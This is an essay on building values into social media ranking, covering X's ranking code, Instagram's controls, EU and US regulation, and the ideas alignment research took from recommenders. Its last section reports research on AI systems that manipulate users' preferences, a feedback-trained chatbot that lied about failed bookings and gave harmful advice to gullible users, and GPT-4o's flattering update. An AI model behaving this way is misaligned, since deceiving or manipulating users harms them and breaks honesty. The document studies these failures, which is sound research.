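X says in the notes accompanying the code that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A neural network instead predicts what each user will do next from that user's history. This matters for building values into a feed because designers would use a hand-built feature to score posts for clickbait or constructive argument. A network trained on likes and replies will learn to recognize constructive posts only if doing so helps it predict likes or replies.

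The claim needs some qualification, though. After adding up the predictions, X makes five adjustments with numbers that somebody chose, as JOPR found in the August code:

- It pushes posts with more negative than positive predictions below all the others.
- It can lift one little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th place.
- It keeps 100% of the score of an author's first post, 62.5% of the second and 43.75% of the third, down to a minimum of 25%.
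- It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts, and of replies and reposts, by 0.75.
- It spreads out posts that are too similar to one another.

Another hand-set rule raises the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for an original post by someone you follow who also follows you. If the model predicts a 4% chance that you will reply to such a post, that adds 0.8 to the post's score instead of 0.2. In July X also began to rank replies higher when they come from accounts the reader follows, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

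So X does act on some values, including variety, a chance for newcomers, and conversation between friends. None of these rules depends on whether a post is accurate or kind, or whether anyone was glad to have read it. X's feed can include a survey at position 12, but JOPR's named terms do not include predicted survey answers.

X has also begun to deal with posts that push people to reply, share or click. Mick found labels for such posts in the code from early December 2026. A post labeled as pushing for replies is supposed to get no points for predicted replies. This follows the three-step pattern that Stray and colleagues described in 2021. But one switch is missing from the public code, so readers can't tell whether the rule is in force. Mick also found a 70% cut for certain strangers' posts, named "negativity", which X had built but left switched off.

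X's next step seems to be a better measure of behavior. In October 2026 Musk said that the company was developing models to predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). YouTube reduced clickbait with a similar change in 2012. X's change might not bring its feed closer to what people say they value, however. Stanford HAI, describing the 2026 audit of X feeds, reports that the feed moves further from users' values as the algorithm gets better at reading their behavior.

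### Topics instead of values on Instagram

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature instead shows users the topics that the system has inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove some. Instagram began testing it for short videos in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, according to *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026).

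This is more than most platforms offer, and it spares users from having to teach the system one post at a time. But choosing topics is a crude way to express values. A user who removes politics to avoid angry posts also loses the calm explanation of a new tax. The list has no option for political posts that treat opponents fairly, which is the kind of request the experiments with language models were designed to meet.

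The people who would benefit may also never find the list. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has said the company wants to make the feature "more present and useful", and that it is testing a panel users open by pulling down the home screen. Meta has good evidence of how much the default matters. According to a 2021 internal document that Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden, nearly fifty times the share who had switched the setting on themselves.

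### What stays inside the companies

All of this comes from announcements, leaks, court documents and papers that companies chose to publish, and each kind of source distorts the picture differently. The leaks are mostly from Facebook, and mostly from before late 2021, so Facebook's failures are easier to list than TikTok's or YouTube's, though not necessarily more numerous. Company papers tend to describe changes that worked. Meta has published the survey model that improved its video recommendations, but outsiders wouldn't know if it had tried others that failed. Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom worked for platforms at the time, say that much of the practice remains private.

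Knowing that a ranking formula includes a term is of little use without knowing the term's weight, and among the largest platforms only X publishes its weights. Even with X, readers have to trust that the public code matches the code it runs. X described its January code as representative of its internal model, apart from changes needed for scale. PPC Land took this as an admission that the two differ.

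The closing of a team is just as hard to interpret, because its members may continue their work under other managers or the work may end. To find out, a researcher would need to count the launches that the company changed or stopped for reasons other than engagement, and compare the counts from before and after the team closed. No platform has released such a record.

### Why the changes went no further

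Cost explains part of the retreat. Technology companies cut staff heavily from late 2022, and a team that brings in no revenue is an obvious target. But Meta had more than 80,000 employees when it closed a team of about two dozen, so it saved very little. Cost better explains the loss of shared tools. Google's Jigsaw has told developers that it will shut down the Perspective API after 2026. Two of the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge depended on it. A language model can now produce similar scores, but researchers will lose a free measure that they could all use in the same way.

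A change of owner explains most of what happened at Twitter. Zuckerberg has controlled Meta throughout, so ownership can't explain what happened there. Politics fits the timing better, at least for Meta's two reversals on political content.

Weak evidence also held the companies back, though less visibly. At Facebook, even the 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" produced barely significant changes, or none, in how satisfied people were with the feed. According to one internal document, measures of user sentiment were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A manager who wants to keep a term in the formula despite its drawbacks has to show colleagues some benefit, and a two-week test will seldom reveal one. Weak evidence better explains why companies didn't adopt broader values than why they abandoned some they had already adopted.

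The simplest explanation is that companies adopted values where doing so brought users back, though I doubt it is complete. It fits the demotion of clickbait, Pinterest's matching of skin tones and Meta's survey of users' interests, and it implies that no company would rank for tolerance or for musicians' livelihoods. But Cunningham and colleagues mention other motives for caring about quality, including advertisers, app stores, the press, regulators and conscience. Retention alone does not easily explain Facebook's decision to stop counting angry reactions.

 

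Outside pressure can also change what a company considers possible. According to DiResta and Kramer, Meta said for years that making its apps much safer would break them, then agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of almost every US state.

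## What have laws and settlements required of ranking?

Meta's agreement with the attorneys general is one of many recent attempts by governments to change how companies rank posts. Most of these rules require companies to explain their ranking, study the risks, or let people turn off personalized ranking. A few forbid personalized ranking for children, but none requires feeds to promote a particular value.

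### Europe's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time.

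A company can comply without revealing much. In the three-post example, it could write that comments matter more than clicks because they are a better sign of interest. Nobody could tell from this that a comment has five times the weight of a click, or that the angry political post comes first.

Article 38 applies only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, which means analyzing personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Platforms can comply in ways such as offering a chronological feed or a list of the most popular videos in the country, though the list still rewards engagement.

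The largest platforms must also assess "systemic risks" (Article 34) and reduce them (Article 35), for instance by adapting their recommenders. The risks include harm to elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being (Verfassungsblog, 2026). This is the closest the Act comes to a list of values, but it names harms to avoid rather than goals to pursue. A feed of how-to guides or of friends' photos could meet these requirements, so the company still has to decide what to show.

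### The cases against TikTok

The European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025. It fined X £104 million, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, for failings over verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, none of which concerned ranking.

Two months later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) cited the app's "highly personalised" recommender alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The Commission judged TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and said the company needed to change the basic design of its service. The DSA does not use the term "addictive design", as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) points out, so the case rests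 on the duties to assess and reduce risks. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission went further, with a preliminary finding against TikTok. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, according to officials, this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking.

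The investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", and argued that the harm comes from repetition. They also found that TikTok's own remedies, refreshing the feed and tapping "not interested", help only temporarily. The Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos based on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time.

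These findings are preliminary, and TikTok can contest them. If the Commission confirms them, TikTok faces a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this secrecy also makes its results hard for outsiders to check.

### "Solely" on engagement

In September 2026 the Commission proposed another law, the KIDS Act, which would turn some of the DSA's guidelines on protecting minors into binding rules (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The rules would cover everyone under 18 and any adult whose age the platform has not established.

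Accounts of the EU KIDS Act's rule on ranking differ. According to Martin, platforms could not rely "solely" on engagement signals when recommending content to children. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that recommenders would have to drop implicit engagement signals for minors.

A rule against relying solely on engagement would restrict TikTok much less than a ban on implicit signals. TikTok already adds predicted survey answers to its ranking, so it could argue that it complies with the first rule. Even a survey term too small to change the order of any posts might be enough to comply. A ban on implicit signals would stop TikTok from using viewing time, the most plentiful data a video app has.

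The European Parliament still has to consider the proposal. In November 2025, it had already called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

### Bans and a settlement in the United States

Some American states have gone further than the EU. In September 2026 California banned personalized feeds and autoplay for under-16s, as Stanciuc reported in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (2026). Google, Meta and TikTok are challenging the ban in federal court, according to Calvert's *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided* (2026).

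The companies are also fighting an earlier California law that requires parents' consent before a platform algorithmically recommends posts to anyone under 18. Meta told a court that it would have to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). From early 2027, a New York law will stop platforms from using minors' personal data to recommend content, MediaPost's *NY Social Media Restrictions Take Effect In January* (2026) reports.

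Meta's settlement requires less of its ranking. The states had accused the company of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and of misleading families about the risks. The California Attorney General (2026) announced the deal on 26 August, after the trial had begun, on behalf of a coalition of 51 attorneys general (52 by Instagram's count). According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it as a court-enforceable consent judgment the same day.

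Meta will pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years under a multistate settlement. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Within six months, Meta must cut teenagers off after two hours a day, lock them out overnight, and hide like counts by default.

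The main term on ranking is an opt-out. Instagram's help page says that from December 2026 US teenagers can choose a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, newest first. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the change at the start of that month. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can make this feed the default, but the teenager can still open the algorithmic one.

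Under the settlement, like counts are hidden by default, but teenagers and parents have to find the chronological feed and turn it on. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the feed is opt-in and that Meta may still use behavioral data to keep people on the app. Meta's own test of hiding like counts supports the first objection, because few users changed the default.

### Australia's proposal and Mosseri's reply

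Australia may apply a similar rule to adults. Its draft Digital Duty of Care bill would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off, according to *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026). *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) instead describes the plan as making feeds chronological unless users opt in to the algorithm. A chronological default would probably affect far more people than a prompt, since most users never change a default.

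Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, responded at a press briefing in Australia on 10 September 2026. He said that on a chronological feed, engagement can fall by up to 50%, satisfaction scores drop sharply, and posts from companies, brands and publishers fill the feed. Constantin's account of the briefing cites no study or data for these claims.

The claim about engagement is plausible, because earlier experiments also found that people use chronological feeds less. But it is a weak objection to this bill because, as Constantin points out, the bill's supporters think people spend too much time on these apps and want them to use the apps less.

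A large drop in satisfaction would harm users, but the public evidence doesn't show one. The Twitter users Milli and colleagues surveyed liked the ranked feed only slightly more than a chronological one. Instagram could be different, particularly for people who follow many brands. Judging the claim would require knowing what Instagram asked, and whether it assigned people to the chronological feed at random or surveyed those who had chosen it.

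Mosseri's point about brands is stronger, because a chronological feed favors whoever posts most often, and that is seldom a user's friends. Constantin replies that professional accounts post so much because Instagram's ranking rewarded it. Even if that is true, they would have no reason to stop if Instagram removed the ranking.

### Amplified compared with what?

A legislature could instead forbid platforms to "amplify" harmful posts. But amplifying a post means showing it more than some other feed would have, and nobody has agreed on which feed to use for the comparison. Suppose the angry political post gets 100,000 views in a platform's ranked feed (all the figures are invented).

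| Feed used for comparison | Views the post would get there | Apparent effect of the platform's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | 50,000 | Doubled its audience |
| Engagement only, without quality terms | 200,000 | Halved its audience |
| Every post gets the same number of views | 200 | Multiplied its audience by 500 |

A critic would choose the first or third comparison, and the company would choose the second, but none is neutral. A chronological feed rewards frequent posting, and giving every post equal views would fill the feed with spam. TikTok mostly shows people videos from strangers. Many videos there would get no views from a feed of followed accounts, so any audience would count as amplification.

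Researchers measured political amplification on Twitter in 2021 using the company's chronological control group as the baseline. A court would rarely have such a group, and would still have to decide whether it was the right comparison. Checking that an app has a working "off" switch is much easier. In the November case against TikTok, the Commission avoided the need for a baseline by looking at how often similar videos repeat, although it will have to decide how much repetition is too much.

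### Why governments regulate design

A government order requiring a company to promote particular kinds of posts could violate the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated choosing and ranking posts under a platform's own content standards as protected expression. It did not decide whether feeds that respond solely to users' behavior are also protected.

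For value alignment, this means a state may find it easier to ban ranking by behavior than to require ranking for tolerance, because a company that ranks for civil debate has a stronger claim to be expressing something than one that only predicts clicks. Courts may strike down the bans too. In October 2026 California was still defending its parental-consent law in a federal appeals court, arguing that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

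A settlement partly avoids the constitutional problem because the company agrees to the terms. *Meta's Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* (Stonelake, 2026) argues that Meta's settlement proves such requirements are feasible, but that they would not survive constitutional review if a law imposed them broadly. Stonelake is a former Meta marketing director who has sued the company.

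The EU has a different reason to avoid judging content. Its member states traditionally decide which media are unsuitable for children, because the answer depends on national culture. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that features such as notifications and recommenders raise fewer of these cultural questions, so the Commission can regulate them under its power over the EU's internal market.

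People would still disagree about values without these legal limits. Many would support a law against showing endless dieting videos to a 14-year-old with an eating disorder. But to require more "tolerance," lawmakers would have to decide whether an angry post about police violence counts for or against it, and each new government could change the answer.

### A duty to serve long-term value

In March 2025, the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposed that companies design recommenders for "long-term user value", meaning what users want when they think ahead. Each company would choose how to do this.

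The proposal is stricter about evidence, since a company could not rely on people's engagement with what it showed them. It could use users' settings and survey answers, as well as predictions of how other users would answer. It could also ask small groups of users to deliberate at length and apply their conclusions to everyone. The institute's fuller report, *Better Feeds*, also recommends long-running holdout experiments with published results. Such an experiment on Instagram could have shown whether Mosseri was right about satisfaction.

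This proposal would make the company improve the ranking that most people keep, rather than let people escape a bad one with an off switch. But it would be harder to enforce, because the institute treats regret among "meaningful numbers" of users as a sign of failure without setting a threshold. A company might also argue that Meta's question about whether people expect to return for similar posts measures long-term value.

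The proposal also covers only what users want for themselves. Some users want to see attacks on their political opponents, so a feed could meet the proposal's standard and still harm the people being attacked.

### Did the research influence the rules?

Research on value alignment most clearly influenced *Better Feeds*, which Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer co-wrote with others, but that is a proposal, not a law. The Commission's demand that TikTok follow users' explicit wishes resembles what Stray and colleagues recommended in 2021. However, officials told Martin that the KIDS Act's rule on engagement came directly from their TikTok investigation, and they did not mention the research on value alignment.

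These rules don't require companies to adopt the research agenda's other main ideas, which are letting creators or affected communities help set the objective, favoring posts that opposing groups approve of, and choosing from a list of values. Most of the rules protect minors, but the browser-extension experiments recruited adults, so those experiments offer little guidance on what a teenager's feed should contain.

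If the Commission makes TikTok rank by what people say they want, the company will probably have to predict most users' wishes from their behavior, including the viewing time that the Commission wants it to stop relying on. Survey researchers already know that few users state their wishes and that models predict the missing answers poorly.

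## What did AI alignment researchers take from this work?

In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon predicted that work on recommenders would help researchers align far more powerful AI. They thought that running an aligned recommender for the public would also be the best available test of whether an AI system can withstand attack, because intelligence agencies try to manipulate feeds and companies try to trick search engines.

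Many ideas have moved from alignment to recommenders. Stray and colleagues borrowed inverse reward design in 2021, and in 2026 Kuaishou adapted a technique for training language models to rank its videos. Separating three kinds of link helps show what alignment researchers took in return. A link is documented if the later work cites the earlier work, shares an author with it or acknowledges its influence. The two fields can also develop similar ideas in parallel because they face similar problems. Finally, alignment researchers may use recommenders as an analogy without adopting any method or finding.

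| Idea in AI alignment | Link to recommender research | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommenders as an example of a wrong objective | Analogy only | The example is older than most of the research |
| AI that changes what people want | Documented | Shared authors and citations |
| A chatbot that learned to flatter | Parallel | OpenAI ran into a similar problem and did not mention recommenders |
| "Full-stack alignment" | Documented | A shared author, and recommenders as a running example |
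| The moral graph | Parallel | Its authors drew on philosophers |
| Public involvement in a language model's rules | Mostly parallel | Similar methods, but little sign of borrowing |

### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used recommenders as a warning in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell argued that a system built to maximize clicks will do better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to simply show people what they like. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

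For a recommender system to learn to push people toward extreme views, it has to plan for future clicks, since a system that considers only the next click gains nothing from changing anybody. Its recommendations must be able to change what people want, and people with extreme views must be easier to predict. The gain also has to be large enough for the system to discover it.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes Russell's passage and questions the last point. Its author accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way, but expects noise to swamp any gain from changing people, particularly when a system can get more clicks by showing them what they already like. The author adds that YouTube might introduce someone to a new channel because they will then watch its other videos, which makes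 their behavior easier to predict even though their preferences may not have changed.

Simulations show that the mechanism is possible. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard algorithm learned to increase its reward by shifting its simulated users' tastes. In the mathematical model in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), the system does no planning, but it learns that someone slightly prefers one item and recommends it more often, which narrows the person's preferences. The researchers chose how their simulated users would react, so neither result shows that real people react the same way.

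The evidence from real people is mixed:

- Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, analyzed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and found that changing preferences had become harder. This is the closest to a test of Russell's claim, but it covers only users whose preferences did change, and has no comparison group without recommendations.
- *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalized rankings that rewarded engagement led people to more extreme content.
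- Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, manipulated YouTube-style recommendations for nearly 9,000 people, with little effect on their views. But people watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.
- Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks of X's algorithm changed some opinions. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 40.9% of those who switched to the algorithm had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who did not switch. Partisanship didn't change.

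The result from X suggests that a recommender can influence opinions, at least among people new to it. It doesn't show that the algorithm changed people to make them easier to predict, and Gauthier and colleagues did not measure predictability. Their explanation is that people began following accounts the algorithm had shown them, which is closer to the YouTube channel example than to what Russell described.

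A company could test the claim directly by randomly assigning some users to a system that optimizes for long-term clicks and others to one that optimizes only for the next click. After a year, it would show both groups the same random posts and check which group's choices were easier to predict.

### Measuring changes in what people want

Russell's claim led to research on how to measure such changes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed that, before launching a new recommender, companies estimate how it would change its users. Russell was a co-author, as was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues. Carroll and colleagues conceded that the extent of harmful influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

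Their method has four steps:

1. Collect records of what past users saw and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each user's preferences from those choices and predict how they will change.
3. Simulate the same users with the new recommender.
4. Penalize the recommender if their preferences move too far from a "safe" baseline.

One such baseline is what users would have come to prefer if they had received random recommendations. The penalty adds up a difference for every item the user chooses:

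penalty = Σ (item's value to the user under the new recommender − its value under the baseline)

Suppose a user would come to value the angry political post at 0.9 with the new recommender, but at 0.3 with random recommendations (the figures are invented). Each time the user chose such a post, the penalty would grow by 0.6. A how-to guide that the user valued at 0.5 in both cases would add nothing to the penalty.

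In simulations, a recommender that maximized long-term engagement pushed users toward the same narrow set of preferences. One that optimized only for the next choice did so less. The long-term system scored 35% worse than the short-term one on Carroll and colleagues' measure, and the short-term one scored 40% worse than a system trained with the penalty.

The penalty also discourages good changes. If a recommender led a listener to love jazz, the recommender would be penalized if random songs would not have had the same effect. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that designers need to know which preferences people want to have. That knowledge would help in the jazz case, but a recommender might also influence which preferences people want to have.

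### Which version of a person should AI serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the problem from recommenders to AI in general. Most alignment methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. Carroll and colleagues let the rule change over time and let the AI influence it. A recommender that maximizes long-term engagement then maximizes:

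total reward = Σ R_θₜ(what happens at step t)

Here θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences, and R_θₜ is how they would score events when in that state.

In one example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. Bob scores the first step at −100 because he doesn't want to become one. Once he has changed, he scores each further step at +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will always show him the videos.

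Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because a system that optimizes only for the next click will show clickbait. It doesn't account for the trust it will lose. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this. Longer planning can remove the incentive to show clickbait, but it can also give the system a reason to change the user.

They compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each.

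| Whose judgment counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI can gain by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | The AI has even more freedom to manipulate the person |
| The person at the start | The person may be unable to change their mind later |
| The person as they would have been without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
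| The person at each moment, if the AI doesn't alter how they change | The AI may do almost nothing |
| The person now, considering only the next step | The AI ignores later harm |
| One version of the person that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible version, all of which must prefer the AI's plan to no AI | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable plan |

The last objective resembles bridging, which requires approval from opposing groups, except that here the opponents are versions of the same person. Bob's earlier and later selves disagree about the videos, so the AI has to leave him alone. This is only an analogy, since Carroll and colleagues did not present their objective as a form of bridging.

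Alignment researchers compare the standard way of training language models to letting a person judge the result at the end. People rate the model's answers after reading them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. An answer can therefore get a high rating because it flatters the reader or hides a problem.

### Training chatbots on thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this danger with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They compared their training method to that of recommenders, which also learn from repeated rounds of user feedback. Several people worked on both recommender systems and AI alignment, including Carroll and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote this paper and the Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues.

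The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In most of the tests, the same model also simulated the users, who gave the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of training, they collected new conversations and repeated the process.

The chatbot soon learned harmful behavior. When a flight booking failed, it told the user the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. It also encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, because they rewarded encouragement.

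In another test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, and the chatbot learned to give it to those users while treating the others normally. As with a feed, averaging the results across all users would hide this harm. But the researchers had written the vulnerable users' backgrounds to suggest that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real users may give fewer clues.

Two remedies gave mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but didn't reduce the harmful behavior much. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes taught the chatbot to manipulate more subtly.

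### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

A milder form of the problem appeared in a commercial chatbot about five months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

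In an example with invented figures, the main signal favors the candid answer, but users are more likely to approve of the flattering one.

| Answer | Main reward | Predicted approval | Total with approval weighted at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.14 |

The arithmetic is the same as in a recommender's scoring formula, where a new term with enough weight can override the main signal even when that signal is still included.

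OpenAI's launch decision also resembled those at social media companies, where short tests can mislead. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small test suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum.

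The comparison with engagement ranking is imperfect, and in some ways the chatbot's case is more worrying. A thumbs-up is an opinion, so it is closer to the item-level surveys that researchers recommend than to a click. But people can apparently approve of an answer that is bad for them, just as they can click on a post that is bad for them. The ratings also come from users who choose to give them, not from a random sample. And a chatbot can write whatever will please the user, while a feed can only choose among existing posts.

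Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argued in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that people regret their time on platforms partly because of bad incentives and partly because platforms wrongly assume that what people do reveals what they want. OpenAI's mistake fits this explanation, since the company withdrew the update within days, once it understood the problem.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user tests look good. Ethics and integrity teams at social media companies seldom had that kind of power. The promise does not specify who can block a launch or how often they will.

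### Values that survive the company's metrics

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues drew a broader lesson from recommenders in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), arguing that aligning an AI system with its operator isn't enough if the operator's own goals conflict with what people value. Ivan Vendrov co-authored both this paper and the 2021 one.

In their main example, a user's wish for meaningful connection passes up through a "stack" of institutions. The recommender measures it as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. Each level receives only the number from the level below. A better recommender would therefore be hard to keep if the company still judged it by daily users, much as new launches can undo a change to a scoring formula.

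Edelman and colleagues criticize two common ways of representing values. Preferences record what somebody chose but not why, so an addiction can look the same as a deeply held value. Written principles are easier to understand but leave too much open to interpretation. For example, an AI system told to "be helpful" could answer a student's take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

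As an alternative, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record why something matters and how it relates to other values. If a user asked for help with healthy living, an assistant might find out that they wanted energy and enjoyment rather than the best possible blood test results. The researchers acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical.

One of their proposals is an intermediary that would negotiate for thousands of users and pay each AI company according to how much its customers flourish. Recommender research suggests this would be difficult, because measures of well-being change so little that the intermediary would struggle to tell which company had earned its payment. Paying for narrower results, such as fewer users who regret their time on a service, would be more practical.

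### The moral graph

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had already built one such model, the moral graph. It is meant to find values that people with opposing opinions can accept. Edelman and colleagues say that participants considered how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion.

A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. A poll would probably have split the participants into two camps, but in an interview, someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might, on reflection, care about whether the girl could talk to experienced people she trusts. The method treats such a consideration as a value if it matters to the person as more than a means to something else.

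Participants then compared pairs of values and said whether a person who moved from one to the other in this situation would become wiser. Each judgment counted toward an arrow between the two values, and an algorithm used the arrows to find the values that the group considered wisest.

This differs from the Borda count in the Pittsburgh food project, where participants' models ranked the options themselves. For example, 60 of 100 people might prefer that the chatbot recommend against an abortion, yet 80 might agree that helping the girl find a trusted adviser is wiser than telling her what to do. With a vote on the answer, the chatbot would recommend against an abortion, while with the moral graph it would help her find an adviser.

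In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is encouraging on such a divisive subject, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained on those values would give better advice, because turning values into answers is a separate step.

The AI interviewer could also influence the result. Edelman and colleagues warn that when people discuss their values with an AI system, it is hard to separate their own views from suggestions they merely accept. The moral graph relies on this kind of conversation. Its rules for what counts as a value can filter out slogans, but they can't show whether a value came from the person or the AI system.

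The graph's emphasis on considered judgment resembles what Stray and colleagues recommended for feeds in 2021. But the inspiration for the graph came from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, so the two ideas seem to have developed in parallel.

### Choosing rules for language models

Chatbot developers, like recommender designers, have to decide how their system should behave when its users disagree about it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that one default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

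Some developers have asked the public to help write the rules for language models. In collective constitutional AI, people propose principles for a model and vote on them. Related projects use Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and see which ones divide or unite different groups. This resembles bridging, since a statement that unites opposing groups could become a rule. But the idea didn't necessarily come from Community Notes or any other recommender, because work on language models and work on feeds both draw on older methods of public deliberation and voting.

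*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* proposes a vote like the one in Pittsburgh. This is the best-documented link to alignment research, but the Pittsburgh vote was part of a food charity's matching system, not a social media feed.

Rules for a chatbot also raise a problem that Community Notes mostly avoids. The public has to approve a general principle before knowing how the model will apply it, whereas raters on X judge a particular note under a particular post. Edelman and colleagues give the example of the rule "The AI should be fun". People on both sides of politics might approve it, but it gives little guidance on how to answer someone whose father has just died.

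Another approach, generative social choice, uses people's known preferences to predict what they would approve in new situations. It could make decisions much faster than repeated votes. Edelman and colleagues object that it assumes people's preferences stay the same and that nobody is accountable for the predictions. A company that predicts survey answers for a feed has the same problems, though it can ask more users afterwards what they thought of a post.

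### Experiments on real people

In the studies described here, alignment researchers took little from the long field experiments on recommenders. Carroll and colleagues simulated their users in 2022 and worked mainly with mathematical examples in 2024. Williams and colleagues used language models as users. Real people took part in the moral graph study, but they answered questions about whether a process was fair, not about how a chatbot affected their lives.

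OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomized study of chatbots' psychosocial effects, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* links to. Such studies can measure outcomes that thumbs-up ratings can't, such as loneliness and dependence.

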